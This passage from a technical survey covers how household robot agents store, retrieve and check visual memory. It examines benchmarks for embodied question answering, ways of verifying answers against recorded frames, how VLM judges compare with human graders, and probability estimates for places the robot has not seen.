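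The algorithm never selects a frame that shows only bare bathroom floor, because the frame contains no detected object. Even if the robot photographed the dry floor clearly, it could have no picture of it left when the owner asks the two questions.

Spatiotemporal knowledge graphs add events and their order to places and objects. Garg and colleagues mention one kind that software can build from single-camera video without a 3D reconstruction. *SuperNav-1.5* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which is part of a navigation system called HarnessVLN. Its nodes are places, objects and failures. Its links record which places connect, what each place contains, where the agent observed an object from, and where it failed to make progress on a particular goal. For a query, the system takes the three places that match best, adds their neighbours, and returns at most five. A failure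 entry is close to a record that the agent looked for a kettle in a place and did not find it, although an agent can fail to make progress without having searched properly.

SuperNav-1.5 pairs a flat map with notes that the agent writes. Each note has a name, a description, some facts and the robot's position at the time. Agents of this type commonly receive only the last image of each movement, so one could drive past a kettle without the reasoning model receiving an image of it. To reduce such misses, a small VLM captions the views along the way and is told not to guess the type of room or what might be hidden. The main agent finds notes by name or by a literal text search, so a search for "kettle" would miss a note about an "electric jug".

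Several parts of the agent can also share the record. In MemoryEQA, a system by Zhai and colleagues, the planner that chooses the route, the module that decides when to stop, and the model that answers all use the same memory. It stores images, object descriptions, positions and past decisions as lists of numbers, and retrieves the entries closest to the question and the current view. Zhai and colleagues tested the system on questions about several objects in different parts of a home. Accuracy was 34.3% when no module had access to the memory and 35.1% when only the stopping module did. It rose to 46.8% when the answering model also had access, and to 51.2% when the planner did too. The planner's access mainly reduced movement, cutting the normalised number of steps from 0.69 to 0.40.

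### Four failures and how to separate them

When an agent gets the kettle question wrong, the record may have failed in one of four ways, each needing a different fix.

| Failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Never seen | The camera never faced the worktop with the kettle | Search every frame of the run. If none shows the kettle, no memory could have supplied it |
| Seen and not stored | Frame 212 shows the kettle, but the record has neither the frame nor an entry | Give the answering model frame 212 and ask again |
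| Stored and not retrieved | The record has a note about the kettle, but the answering model never received it | Give the model the note and change nothing else |
| Stored and out of date | The note was right at nine, but someone has since moved the kettle | Ask where the kettle was at nine and where it is now, and compare both answers with its true positions |

If the model is given the correct, current entry and still answers wrongly, the error is in how it interprets the evidence. A tester should also supply the same number of images each time, because the number can reveal the answer. Garg and colleagues found that for 69 of 116 questions about how many rooms a route visited, the number of images supplied matched the correct answer.

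To compare two memory designs, the tester has to keep the agent's trajectory fixed. An agent's memory influences where it goes next, so one design may lead it into the kitchen while another leaves it in the hall. A difference in scores could then come from what the agents saw as well as from what they stored. The tester can avoid this by recording one run, building both memories from the same frames, and having the same model answer the same questions from each memory.

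OpenEQA's fixed recordings allow this kind of comparison. Ali and colleagues list GPT-4's scores as 33.5% without images, 36.5% and 38.9% with text descriptions from two kinds of scene graph, and 43.6% with captions of individual frames. The graphs contained little of the information needed to answer these questions, probably because their builders had to choose what to describe before any questions were asked.

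Ali and colleagues also took GraphPad apart on 184 of these questions, starting from four frames per recording.

| Record given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four frames | 32.9% |
| Frames and scene graph | 34.6% |
| Frames and log of frame contents | 42.5% |
| Frames, graph and log | 46.9% |
| The same, with the option to re-read frames | 50.5% |

The graph alone added less than two points, and the log added almost ten. With an index to the frames, the model could find out what they contained. Re-reading frames recovers things that the camera saw but the graph left out. It added 3.6 points, or about seven of the 184 questions, a gain small enough to be uncertain. The model did slightly worse when it could re-read only one or two frames than when it could re-read none.

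On the full benchmark, GraphPad scored 55.3%, compared with 52.3% for the same VLM given up to 25 frames directly. Ali and colleagues stress that GraphPad starts with only five frames, but its total image use isn't five times lower, because it can request more frames and a VLM has already processed the regularly sampled frames to build the graph.

FindingDory uses a fixed trajectory recorded by a scripted agent. The agent has full knowledge of a simulated home and moves 2 to 11 objects to new places, producing a history of 400 to 3,500 frames. The model under test then gets this history and an instruction such as "Navigate to the object you interacted with immediately after the mug". There are 60 task types, with 5,876 instances for evaluation. The history contains the evidence for nearly all of them, which largely rules out missing observations as an explanation for failure.

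Models from 2024 and 2025 did poorly. GPT-4o chose a correct frame in 27.3% of tasks and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 25.7%, while two open models scored between 13% and 16%. An agent that first turned the video into text summaries did worst, which suggests that the summaries left out evidence it had seen. On tasks with several destinations, the models scored close to zero, although a perfect choice of frames would have solved 99%.

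The main obstacle was apparently picking out the relevant frames, not recognising the objects in them. When Yadav and colleagues gave Gemini 50 to 150 frames from around the moments when the agent handled objects, it named the objects correctly 67% of the time. Giving models more of the history didn't help if they had not been fine-tuned on the task, and often lowered their scores. Fine-tuning an open model raised its score to about 50%, and that model did improve with longer histories. Giving a model the few frames that matter is therefore a better test of whether a record has lost something than giving it every frame.

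### Comparisons in which each agent chooses its route

Most published comparisons of whole systems let every agent explore for itself. In *Beyond Episodic Evaluation*, Cai, Janga and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a series of OpenEQA questions in each home. Without changing the models, the researchers either wiped each agent's memory after every question or carried it over to the next.

| System | Accuracy, wiped | Accuracy, carried over | Path, wiped | Path, carried over |
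|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreEQA (map only) | 43.8% | 46.5% | 84.3 m | 84.3 m |
| MemoryEQA | 61.0% | 62.4% | 43.6 m | 43.9 m |
| 3D-Mem | 25.5% | 58.8% | 5.6 m | 2.6 m |
| Uni-NaVid (memory inside the network) | 36.4% | 37.3% | 12.2 m | 12.4 m |

The table doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that a memory has to tie what the agent saw to 3D geometry before knowledge can build up from one question to the next. With its memory wiped, 3D-Mem travelled 5.6 m, compared with 43.6 m for MemoryEQA, so it probably never saw much of what the questions were about. In one example, it answered a question about the colour of a smoke detector with something about a coat closet, and the paper attributes this to incomplete observation. Carrying the memory over let 3D-Mem pool the views from a dozen short trips, so much of its 33-point gain may come from having seen more. Even with that gain, it scored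 lower than MemoryEQA did with its memory wiped.

It is also somewhat unclear which feature of 3D-Mem deserves the credit. *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* describes its memory as a 3D point cloud with visual features, which the agent searches by location. In the 3D-Mem paper, Yang and colleagues instead describe a set of images that the agent selects by object category, and present it as an alternative to dense 3D representations.

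A trial on a four-legged robot had a similar result, but each system answered only 15 questions, five in each of three indoor places. 3D-Mem's improvement from 20% to 40% represents three more correct answers, and MemoryEQA's from 40% to 47% represents one.

In a more recent comparison in simulated homes, SuperNav-1.5 scored highest, answering 131 of 150 questions correctly (87.3%). Its predecessor SuperNav, which relies on the agent's interaction history, answered 122. FAST-EQA answered 83, 3D-Mem 49, GraphEQA 42 and Uni-NaVid 33. All except Uni-NaVid used GPT-6.1 Sol, so a stronger language model doesn't explain their ranking. Differences in exploration might, because each agent chose its own route. SuperNav-1.5 beat SuperNav by only nine questions, and each ran only once, so it isn't certain that the new memory caused the improvement.

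Guo and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of memory in a navigation test where the agent has to visit several objects in order. They put HarnessVLN's memory and their own into the same SuperNav agent, with the same cameras, model and movement tools. The original agent fully succeeded on 34.0% of 150 tasks, compared with 35.3% with HarnessVLN's memory and 52.0% with the new memory. At the first object, the agent with the new memory did slightly worse than the original, 82.7% against 85.3%, but by the fifth it did better, 60.5% against 39.5%. The agents still took different routes, so the test doesn't fully separate better memory from better exploration. The combined effect may be what matters to a buyer who wants a tool to guide exploration, but it doesn't show which memory would preserve more evidence from the same run.

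### Records that go out of date

Suppose people in the house move a certain cup once every eight hours on average, at random times. The probability that nobody has moved it t hours after the robot saw it is

P(t) = e^(−t/8)

The chance that nobody has moved the cup is 88% after one hour, 61% after four hours, and 5% after a day. If the owner wants to be 95% sure, the robot can rely on the record for about 25 minutes. Under the scoring rule in the previous section, if a wrong answer is twice as bad as a right one is good, the robot should answer only when it is more than two-thirds sure, so it can rely on the record for a little over three hours. A kettle that people move once in ten days would still have a 98% chance of being untouched after four hours.

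The formula assumes that a move is equally likely at any hour, which is wrong for most homes, where objects may move much more around lunch than overnight. Someone may also have moved the cup and put it back, so 61% is a lower limit on the chance that it is there. Even so, the calculation is more sensible than treating every entry in the record as current.

If the robot kept old sightings of the cup instead of overwriting them with the latest one, it could use them to estimate how often the cup is moved. For example, if it checks every four hours and finds the cup unmoved in 6 of 10 checks, the estimated average time between moves is −4 / ln 0.6, or 7.8 hours.

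Several of the memories above would have trouble recording a change even when the robot returns and sees it. 3DSPMR stores a frame only if it shows enough floor that no earlier frame has shown, and it updates its graph only when it stores a frame. It therefore doesn't record a second look at the kitchen that shows the kettle is gone. Cai and colleagues present this rule as a strength because the memory stops growing once the robot has explored the home. MemoryEQA updates an entry only if the position, the viewing angle and the image have all changed. Taken literally, this rule rejects a new picture from the exact spot where the robot took the old one. 3D-Mem adds new objects to its list but has no step for removing old ones, and it picks snapshots by the number of objects they contain, regardless of their age.

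Evidence that an object is absent also goes out of date. The explored share in 3DSPMR only rises, so a worktop that was empty at nine still counts as searched at noon, even if someone put a kettle on it at ten. A map of explored space needs to record when each cell was last observed, just as a list of objects needs a time for each entry.

Some systems update their records when objects move. Ali and colleagues name DynaMem and OpenIN, which do so by fixed rules, and Guo and colleagues describe EvoMemNav, which keeps separate visual entries for each visit. Tests of such records have to distinguish changes the agent saw from changes that happened while it was away. FindingDory covers the first kind, since its agent moves the objects itself and the history always includes their latest positions. SuperNav-1.5's test of repeated visits covers neither, because the protocol doesn't move the objects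 between visits. The agent found 82% of the targets when it returned to each home with its old memory, compared with 78% without it.

To test how a robot handles changes it didn't see, a tester could record one run, move a known share of the objects while the robot is switched off, and then ask it where they are. No system could get all the answers right from its record alone, but calibrated confidence should be near 61% for a four-hour-old sighting of the cup and much higher for the kettle.

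## Checking an answer against the record

Suppose the robot has toured the rest of the kitchen and found a kettle. Its owner asks where the kettle is, and it replies, "It's on the worktop next to the toaster. It's the only one in the house, and nobody has moved it since this morning." It cites frame 212, taken at noon, as evidence. The reply makes three claims, and frame 212 can establish only that the kettle is next to the toaster.

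### One answer, claim by claim

The checker, a person or a program, first splits the answer into claims that could each be true or false on their own. Each claim should include the place and time that the answer's original wording leaves out, as in "At noon, there was a kettle on the kitchen worktop next to the toaster."

Next, the checker finds the frames the agent cited for each claim and decides whether those frames alone establish it, without relying on expectations about kitchens in general. Wu and colleagues had annotators do much the same for the answerable questions in AbstainEQA, selecting every frame with enough visual cues to derive the correct answer. If the cited frames don't establish the claim but other frames in the record do, the claim is supported and only the citation needs correcting. Garg and colleagues separate these two cases because some citations in their benchmark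 are insufficient.

The checker then searches the rest of the record for frames that contradict the answer. The agent picked its citations to support the answer, so they are unlikely to include any. The search should cover every frame that shows the place or the kind of object in question, regardless of when it was recorded. After the search, the checker labels each claim.

| Claim | What the record contains | Label |
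|---|---|---|
| There is a kettle next to the toaster | Frame 212 shows it clearly at noon | Supported |
| It is the only kettle in the house | No frame shows another, but the robot has not seen the bathroom or inside two cupboards | Unsupported |
| Nobody has moved it since this morning | Frame 40, taken at nine, shows the same kettle on the cooker | Contradicted |

An unsupported claim may well be true, so the label "contradicted" applies only when frames show that the claim is false. If two frames conflict, their times may show which one to use. For example, a claim about noon is checked against the frame taken nearest to noon. If the times don't help, the claim is unsupported and the robot should look again.

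Labeling each claim is more useful than giving one verdict on the whole reply, because the owner still learns where the kettle is, and the robot can change "the only one in the house" to "the only one I've seen" and withdraw the rest.

### What each kind of claim needs

To support the answer "There is a kettle", the record needs one frame in which the kettle is large and clear enough to identify. An entry in a log of visible objects is weaker evidence. In Garg and colleagues' benchmark, the simulator logs an object as visible if it fills at least 0.05% of the image. At their resolution, that is about 33 pixels, or a square less than six pixels wide. The log entry is correct because the simulator has the object's label, but a person looking at the frame probably couldn't tell a kettle from a jug at that size.

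Checking a claim about how two objects are related may require a particular viewpoint. Li and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Hong and colleagues' benchmark about whether a cherry is inside a glass flask. From the side, a cherry behind the flask can appear to be inside it. The prompt therefore requires the agent to see from above that the cherry is resting on the inner base before being confident of a "yes", but a visible gap between the two objects is enough for a "no". The agent can also lift the flask to see whether the cherry comes with it.

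"There is no kettle" needs a high explored share and a reliable detector. If a kettle is equally likely to be in any of the possible places, the frames show a share η of those places, and the detector finds a share r of the kettles in view, then the search misses an existing kettle with probability

1 − ηr

If a robot has searched 95% of the places a kettle could be, including inside cupboards (η = 0.95), and its detector finds 80% of visible kettles (r = 0.8), it has a 24% chance of missing a kettle that is there. Even with a detector that finds 99% of visible kettles, the chance is about 6%. Only a perfect search proves absence, so the owner has to choose a limit in advance, such as 5%, and treat "no kettle" as supported only when the chance of a miss is below it. The probability that there is a kettle after a search finds none also depends on how likely one was beforehand.

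*ROAM-Bench* (Ran, Mo and colleagues, 2026) turned requirements like these into automatic checks for 250 tasks in 27 simulated indoor environments. In one example, an agent counting the mugs in a home must also search the rooms without mugs and open a cupboard with a mug inside. The basic check treats a room as observed once the agent enters it. That is too lenient for a question about a kettle, because a robot just inside the kitchen door may have seen very little of the worktop. The stricter check can also require clear views of the targets.

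Checking a count involves checking both presence and absence. To confirm "There are four chairs", the checker needs frames showing four different chairs and a complete search to rule out a fifth. A single frame showing all four is enough to confirm that there are at least four. Otherwise, the checker has to decide which views show the same chair. The count will be too low if the record has merged two chairs by mistake, and too high if it lists one chair twice.

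*REVEAL* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks counts in a similar way for questions about long videos. The evidence must list distinct instances, identify each by a defining attribute, and rule out other totals. Counts deserve this extra care because agents are very bad at counting. The best system in Li and colleagues' comparison correctly answered 14.8% of 270 counting questions from Hong and colleagues' benchmark.

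To confirm a change, the checker needs a frame from before and a frame from after, and must be able to tell that both show the same object or place. To establish that the kettle has left the cooker, for example, the checker needs a later frame that shows the cooker without the kettle, not just one that doesn't include the cooker. The claim that nobody has moved the kettle is much harder to support than the claim that somebody has, because two frames of it in the same spot, three hours apart, are compatible with somebody having made tea and put it back.

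### Scoring support as well as correctness

A developer comparing systems needs a score over many answers. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Destination*, introduced EXPRESS-Bench, which has 2,044 questions about simulated copies of real buildings, and with it a measure of consistency between exploration and answer. A VLM acts as judge and gives each answer two marks. The correctness mark σ runs from 1 to 5. The support mark δ is 1 if the agent's observation is relevant and the answer describes it accurately, 0.5 if the observation is relevant but the description is wrong, and 0 if the agent made the answer up, even if it happens to be right. The score over N questions is

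C = (1/N) Σ (σᵢ × δᵢ / 5) × 100%

Jiang and colleagues' own agent, Fine-EQA, scored 63.95 when every δ was set to 1 and 40.55 with the real support marks. An agent that explored at random fell from 62.75 to 36.95. Part of the drop comes from the answer prompt, which requires the model to guess if the image doesn't contain enough information and to avoid stating uncertainty.

Under this measure, a completely wrong answer still gets a σ of 1, so it scores 20% if the support marks are ignored. The judge receives only the last frame of the run, so a kettle that the agent photographed clearly and then drove past doesn't count as evidence. The single frame is an even bigger problem when the object is absent. One sample question asks whether the bedroom has a dressing mirror, and the correct answer is no. But the judge's prompt says to give a support mark of 0 if the object isn't in the image. Taken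 literally, this makes a correct "no" count as fabricated, however thoroughly the agent searched the bedroom.

Li and colleagues changed the measure for their tests of EviSeek on Hong and colleagues' benchmark. Correctness, s, is 0 or 1. Support, d, depends only on the images that the model received when it answered. It is 1 if they show every decisive fact, 0.5 if they show something relevant but leave a decisive fact open, and 0 if the decisive evidence is missing. An answer can now be wrong and fully supported, which the EXPRESS-Bench marks hardly allow, since a wrong description there reduces δ to 0.5. Averaging over all questions gives four shares that add up to 100%:

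- supported-correct: the average of s × d
- unsupported-correct: the average of s × (1 − d)
- supported-wrong: the average of (1 − s) × d
- unsupported-wrong: the average of (1 − s) × (1 − d)

Suppose the robot answers four questions.

| Question and answer | s | d |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a kettle in the kitchen? "Yes", with a clear frame of it | 1 | 1 |
| Is the bathroom floor wet? "No", which is right, but the robot has never been there | 1 | 0 |
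| How many chairs are at the table? "Three", though the frames clearly show four | 0 | 1 |
| Is the fridge shut? "Yes", which is right, but the frame shows only part of the door | 1 | 0.5 |

Three of the four answers are correct, so accuracy is 75%. The supported-correct share is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0.5) / 4, or 37.5%. Unsupported-correct is also 37.5%, supported-wrong is 25%, and unsupported-wrong is zero. So half of the robot's accuracy comes from answers, or parts of answers, that its frames don't support.

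Because of the half marks, different sets of marks can give the same four shares. If all three correct answers had a d of 0.5 and the wrong one a d of 1, the shares would not change, although no correct answer would be fully supported. Anyone publishing these shares should also publish how many answers received each mark.

Some benchmark scores include unsupported answers by design. When an agent in OpenEQA declined to answer, Majumdar and colleagues replaced its reply with a guess from a language model that had only the question. GPT-4 with one kind of scene graph scored 36.5% with these guesses and 18.5% without them, so about half of its score came from the guesses.

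Ran and colleagues use a yes-or-no version of d, which is 1 if the agent made the observations and took the actions the task requires. Their published totals give the following split for some models, with 250 tasks for each model and 100 for people.

| | Correct, requirements met | Correct, not met | Wrong, met | Wrong, not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.2% | 4.0% | 14.4% | 12.4% |
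| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.8% | 12.0% | 20.8% | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.0% | 14.4% | 23.2% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.4% | 8.8% | 21.6% | 59.2% |
| People | 84.0% | 0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The second column overstates how often the models answered without evidence. Across all seven models, 206 runs ended with a correct result but unmet requirements, and 106 of these came from a task in which the agent has to find two landmarks and then say in which direction its starting point lies. The agent receives its start and end positions, so it can work out the direction without seeing either landmark. In the other tasks, this happened in 100 of 1,540 runs, or 6.5%.

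The split also helps a developer decide what to fix. DeepSeek's model mostly failed to gather what it needed, so it would gain most from better exploration. Claude Opus 5.5 had met the requirements in about half of its wrong answers, and more exploration might do little for those.

### People, a second model, or a query

Human judgment is the usual standard for checking an answer, though people make mistakes. When four people marked 300 answers to OpenEQA questions, each one's marks had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.93 with the others', where 1 would mean the same order. They had the true answers to compare against, and comparing answers with images seems to be harder. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports many errors in the human labels of the benchmarks it used, which had to be corrected before any model was tested. Human checking can also be slow. A person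 can check "there is a kettle" from one frame in seconds, but checking "there is no kettle" might mean looking through 400 frames.

A second VLM is faster, and published figures for its agreement with people range from poor to excellent. GPT-4's scores on the same 300 OpenEQA answers had a correlation of 0.909 with people's scores, nearly as high as the agreement between people. But GPT-4 received no images and only compared the text of the agent's answer with the correct answer, so the figure does not measure how well a model can judge whether frames support a claim.

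Judges that have to use images do worse on many tasks. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter judge's scores had a correlation of 0.402 with human scores over 14 visual tasks and matched them exactly 32.2% of the time. On image captioning, the correlation was 0.906. Each human score for captioning was an average from at least three people, while each score in the other tasks came from one person, so noise in the human scores may explain part of the difference. Combining three judges did no better than using the best one alone.

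An owner deciding whether to trust a single answer should also ignore measures of how well a judge ranks whole systems. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested models on scientific figures, with GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o's ranking of four models had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ranking, which means it swapped one neighbouring pair. On 120 individual answers, its correlation with human judgments was 0.58.

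The most encouraging result comes from *WindowsWorld* (2026), which tests software agents that operate a computer screen. A VLM judged from recorded runs whether an agent had reached 518 intermediate checkpoints. Its agreement with two people's consensus was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. This task is fairly close to checking a claim against a robot's record, because each checkpoint is one specific statement about what happened. The VLM wrongly accepted some checkpoints when the action looked successful but another window covered the result. Similar errors would matter for a robot, which might log "put the kettle in the cupboard" without a frame showing the kettle inside.

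Benchmark judges often receive the true answer, as in OpenEQA, EXPRESS-Bench, and Li and colleagues' grading of support, but a checker at home does not. A judge can use the true answer to identify the decisive facts and look for them. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), which concerns AI-generated images, reports that giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a correct reference substantially reduced the size and variance of its errors. Even with the reference, it matched human experts on only 73.3% of judgements about the process and 78.6% about the result. A checker without a reference would probably do worse, so published agreement figures are best read as upper limits for home use.

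Li and colleagues' judge graded the images without being told the agent's answer, so a confident answer couldn't sway it. This part of their procedure would still work at home. An owner's system could give a second model the question and the cited frames, have it answer independently, and flag the claim if the two answers differ.

Checking one model's answers with another only helps if the two make different mistakes. If each misreads 10% of frames and their errors are independent, both misread the same frame 1% of the time, and the check catches most errors. If the checker is the same model and repeats all its own errors, it approves them all. EXPRESS-Bench could have this problem because GPT-4o-mini wrote its questions and reference answers from the images and also produced the exploring agents' answers. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini is the official judge as well. Jiang and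 colleagues don't compare its scores with human ones, so the effect on the results is unknown.

The remaining option is a symbolic query, in which ordinary code searches a scene graph or log, for example for every kettle seen in the kitchen since nine. It gives the same result each time and doesn't infer objects from what kitchens usually contain. Ran and colleagues' automatic checks are of this type, and they agreed with human reviewers of the same runs 97.4% of the time on the basic requirements and 93.3% on the stricter ones. But those checks use the simulator's own state, which is complete and correct, whereas a robot's scene graph comes from a detector run on the robot's frames. If the detector mistook a jug for a kettle, the query will return a kettle, and nothing in the graph will reveal the mistake.

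Code should also do any calculation the check requires. When Majumdar and colleagues removed the positions and sizes of objects from the scene graphs they gave to language models as text, the models' scores hardly changed. The models were apparently not using this information, so it would be a mistake to ask one to confirm from a graph that the kettle is within a metre of the toaster.

For a household robot, it might be sensible to use queries to find relevant frames, including any that might contradict the answer, and have a VLM from a different developer read them. A person would then look at the few frames behind any claim that could lead to injury if it were wrong, such as a claim that the bathroom floor is dry.

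### Sufficient evidence and wrong answers

In a supported-wrong answer, like "three chairs" in the example, the agent has the evidence but misreads it. Ran and colleagues measured how often this happens in runs that passed their stricter check, which is meant to approximate sufficient evidence. GPT-6 Astra was wrong in 15.9% of its passing runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 34.1%, and DeepSeek's model in 72.9%. People were wrong in 3 of 73, or 4.1%. Each percentage is based on a different set of runs, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between models and people is large.

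REVEAL, Yan and colleagues' system for long videos, has a separate step for deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. It retrieves segments of the video, and a verifier then picks the relevant criteria from a fixed list. For each answer option, the verifier gives every criterion a mark z of 0, 0.5 or 1. The option's score is the weighted average

ρ = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ wₖ

If the highest score among the options is at least 0.7, the system answers. If not, the verifier describes what is missing and the system searches for it, for up to three rounds in total.

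To build the list of criteria, a teacher model that knew the right answer to each training question picked two sets of evidence, one decisive and one on topic but misleading. Yan and colleagues kept a pair only if the answering model was right with the decisive set and wrong both with the misleading set and with no video, so the criteria come from cases in which the evidence determined whether the model answered correctly. This filter removed about 44% of the candidate pairs on one dataset.

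The verifier raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.1% on one benchmark and from 55.0% to 65.9% on another. Retrieving more segments without the verifier was less effective. Accuracy on the first benchmark then peaked at 76.2% with about 128 segments before falling, while the full system needed only about 31.

Yan and colleagues stress that the verifier checks whether the evidence is sufficient, not whether the answer is correct. On a benchmark of recordings from body-worn cameras, the system correctly answered 76.7% of the questions for which the verifier had judged the evidence sufficient, and 57.1% of the others. The verdict is therefore informative, but nearly a quarter of the answers that passed the check were wrong.

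The verifier may cause some of those errors. It counts ruling out an option the same as confirming it, and it needs only one option to reach the threshold. As written, this rule would pass evidence that eliminates one of four options and leaves three open. The same model also describes the video, plans the searches, verifies the evidence and answers the question, so an early misreading could go uncorrected through every step.

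Multiple-choice questions can also make absence look easier to establish than it is. In one example, REVEAL had to decide which of four events a wildlife film doesn't show, and it correctly chose eagles eating animal bodies after finding two more segments. Two segments can't show that something never happens in a long film, but if the other three events appear, the fourth must be the answer. An agent can't use elimination this way when the owner asks whether there is a kettle in the house.

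Yan and colleagues then gave the system the benchmark's own captions and frames from the moments that contain the answer. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points on questions where the verifier had rated the evidence insufficient, but by only 1.4 points where it had rated the evidence sufficient. These percentages fit groups of 77 and 73 questions, which would mean a gain of five correct answers in the first group and one in the second. If so, 17 of the 73 answers the verifier approved were wrong, and the right evidence fixed about one of them. Sending a robot back for another look would probably help as little with such errors, but a different reader of the same frames might catch them.

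## Estimating what an unseen place contains

The checks in the previous section label an answer "unsupported" when no frame establishes it, but such an answer can still be useful. An owner in a shop, wondering whether to buy a kettle, would rather hear "There's probably one in the kitchen, about 65%, but I haven't seen all of it" than nothing. This answer is legitimate because the robot presents it as an estimate with a probability, which evaluators can score by comparing hundreds of such estimates with what is actually there. They couldn't score "probably" without a number, and the owner couldn't tell from a plain "yes" that the robot was guessing.

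### The kettle after an unsuccessful search

Suppose the house has exactly one kettle. Before looking, the robot puts a probability of 0.8 on the kettle being in the kitchen and 0.2 on it being somewhere else. It scans 60% of the kitchen evenly, with a detector that finds 90% of the kettles in view, and finds none. If the kettle is in the kitchen, the chance of this result is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.46. If the kettle is elsewhere, the chance is 1. Bayes' rule then gives

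P(kitchen | none found) = 0.8 × 0.46 / (0.8 × 0.46 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.65

Most of what remains, about 0.56, is the probability that the kettle is in the unseen part of the kitchen. The other 0.08 is the probability that the kettle was in view and the robot failed to detect it.

More generally, let p be the prior and r the share of visible kettles that the detector finds. Let w be the probability that a kettle in the kitchen would be in the part the robot scanned. After an unsuccessful scan, the new probability is

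p′ = p(1 − wr) / (1 − pwr)

The calculation assumes that nobody moves the kettle during the scan, that the detector never mistakes a jug for a kettle, and that the prior suits this house. It also assumes that the kettle is equally likely to be anywhere in the kitchen, so w is 0.6 when 60% of the room has been scanned. This last assumption is the least realistic, because kettles usually stand on a worktop near a socket. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

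| Change to the example | Probability that the kettle is in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| The unseen part is where kettles usually stand (w = 0.2) | 0.77 |
| The scanned part is where kettles usually stand (w = 0.9) | 0.43 |
| The detector finds only half of the visible kettles (r = 0.5) | 0.74 |
| The right prior for this house was 0.2 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the robot has scanned more than half the kitchen but learned almost nothing. A measure of the share of floor area explored, like the one in 3DSPMR, would be the same in the first three rows.

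Scanning the same 60% again would lower the probability from 0.65 to 0.62 if the detector's misses are random. If the detector missed the kettle because this kettle looks like a jug, the second scan will miss it too and leave the probability unchanged.

### Completing the map beyond the view

A robot can use a model that has learned how rooms usually continue beyond the edge of an image, instead of assuming that a kitchen is uniform. Ramakrishnan, Al-Halah and Grauman (2020), in *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation*, trained a network to predict which parts of the floor in front of the robot are free and which are blocked, including parts behind furniture or outside the image. They had complete 3D scans of real buildings, so they could give the network a single view and correct its predictions for the hidden parts.

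They scored the predictions by intersection over union (IoU). For free space, this is the area free in both the predicted and the true map, divided by the area free in either. On 1,034 views from buildings the network had not trained on, the mean IoU for free and blocked space was 56.5%. A map of only what the depth camera showed scored 19.3%, and a map that marked everything as free scored 15.1%. The depth map was bound to score badly because it leaves hidden cells blank. The 56.5% also includes cells in plain view, so accuracy on hidden cells alone was probably lower.

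This map combines what the camera showed with what the network predicted, which is a problem for anyone checking answers later. A cell counts as explored when its state is known, and the network learns to predict that label for hidden cells too. During training, the agent also earned a reward for every cell it got right, whether or not it had looked there. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that an agent that correctly predicts free space behind a table learns not to spend time looking behind tables. This makes mapping efficient, but it would be a problem for a robot that has to say whether there is a puddle behind the table.

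In one reported failure, the agent predicted that a narrow corridor to another room was blocked when it was open, and the agent got stuck in one part of the house. The prediction discouraged it from going to the one place where it could have discovered the error.

Georgakis, Bucher and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Map for Active Semantic Goal Navigation*, predicted the kind of object in each 10 cm square of the floor plan, as well as free and blocked space. One network fills in free and blocked space, and another uses the result to predict the positions of walls, tables, sofas and other objects. They trained four copies on about 900,000 examples from scans of real buildings. They then added about 500,000 more from places where the copies' predictions differed most, since such differences suggest there is more to learn there. In 11 new buildings, the maps scored an IoU of 25.6%, compared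 with 20.1% without the extra examples. The classes were large things like beds and counters, and a kettle would presumably be harder to predict.

Disagreement between copies of the model measures a different kind of uncertainty from the probabilities they predict. Georgakis and colleagues give the example of a spot where the true probability of a sofa, given what the robot has seen, is 30%. A model that predicts 30% is correct whether or not a sofa is there. If four copies predict 28%, 30%, 31% and 31%, they agree closely, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the robot's limited view. If they predict 2%, 10%, 45% and 63%, the average is still 30%, but the copies haven't learned to predict the unseen parts of rooms like this one.

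As the robot moves, the system uses Bayes' theorem to combine its successive predictions. This can make the system overconfident if the predictions all rest on the same evidence. Suppose a network gives a 60% chance of a sofa behind a wall in each of ten nearly identical frames, with "sofa" and "no sofa" equally likely at the start. If the robot treats the ten predictions as independent evidence, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the probability rises to 98%, even though the ten frames contain little more evidence than one.

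### Asking a language model

A language model can supply a prior without training on floor plans. The robot can ask how likely a kitchen is to have a kettle and where in the kitchen it would be, which gives estimates of both p and w. The robot should ask before adding its search results to the prompt. If the prompt includes the fact that the robot searched 60% of the kitchen and found no kettle, the model's answer takes that into account, and applying Bayes' rule afterwards would count the failed search twice.

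To measure whether such percentages are calibrated, evaluators have to record them before tours of real homes and check them afterward. Results on related tasks suggest that general knowledge helps with typical objects in typical homes. In *3D-Belief*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2026) had several agents search simulated houses for a named object. An agent in which Gemini 3.0 chose the moves found it in 45.0% of episodes, while an agent that mapped what it saw and headed for the nearest unexplored areas found it in 27.5%. The agents differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to general knowledge.

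General knowledge helped much less in *GenEx* (Lu, Shu and colleagues, 2024), whose questions about particular scenes were meant to require more than common sense. Given only a text description of the scene, GPT-4o chose the best action 27.7% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

### Generated views

Lu and colleagues later gave GPT-4o generated pictures of places it could not see. Their system, Generative World Explorer, takes one panoramic image and produces a video of what the camera might show if it moved forward. They trained it on computer-generated scenes. In one scenario, a taxi has stopped at a green light for no visible reason, and the agent generates the view from the taxi's position to work out why.

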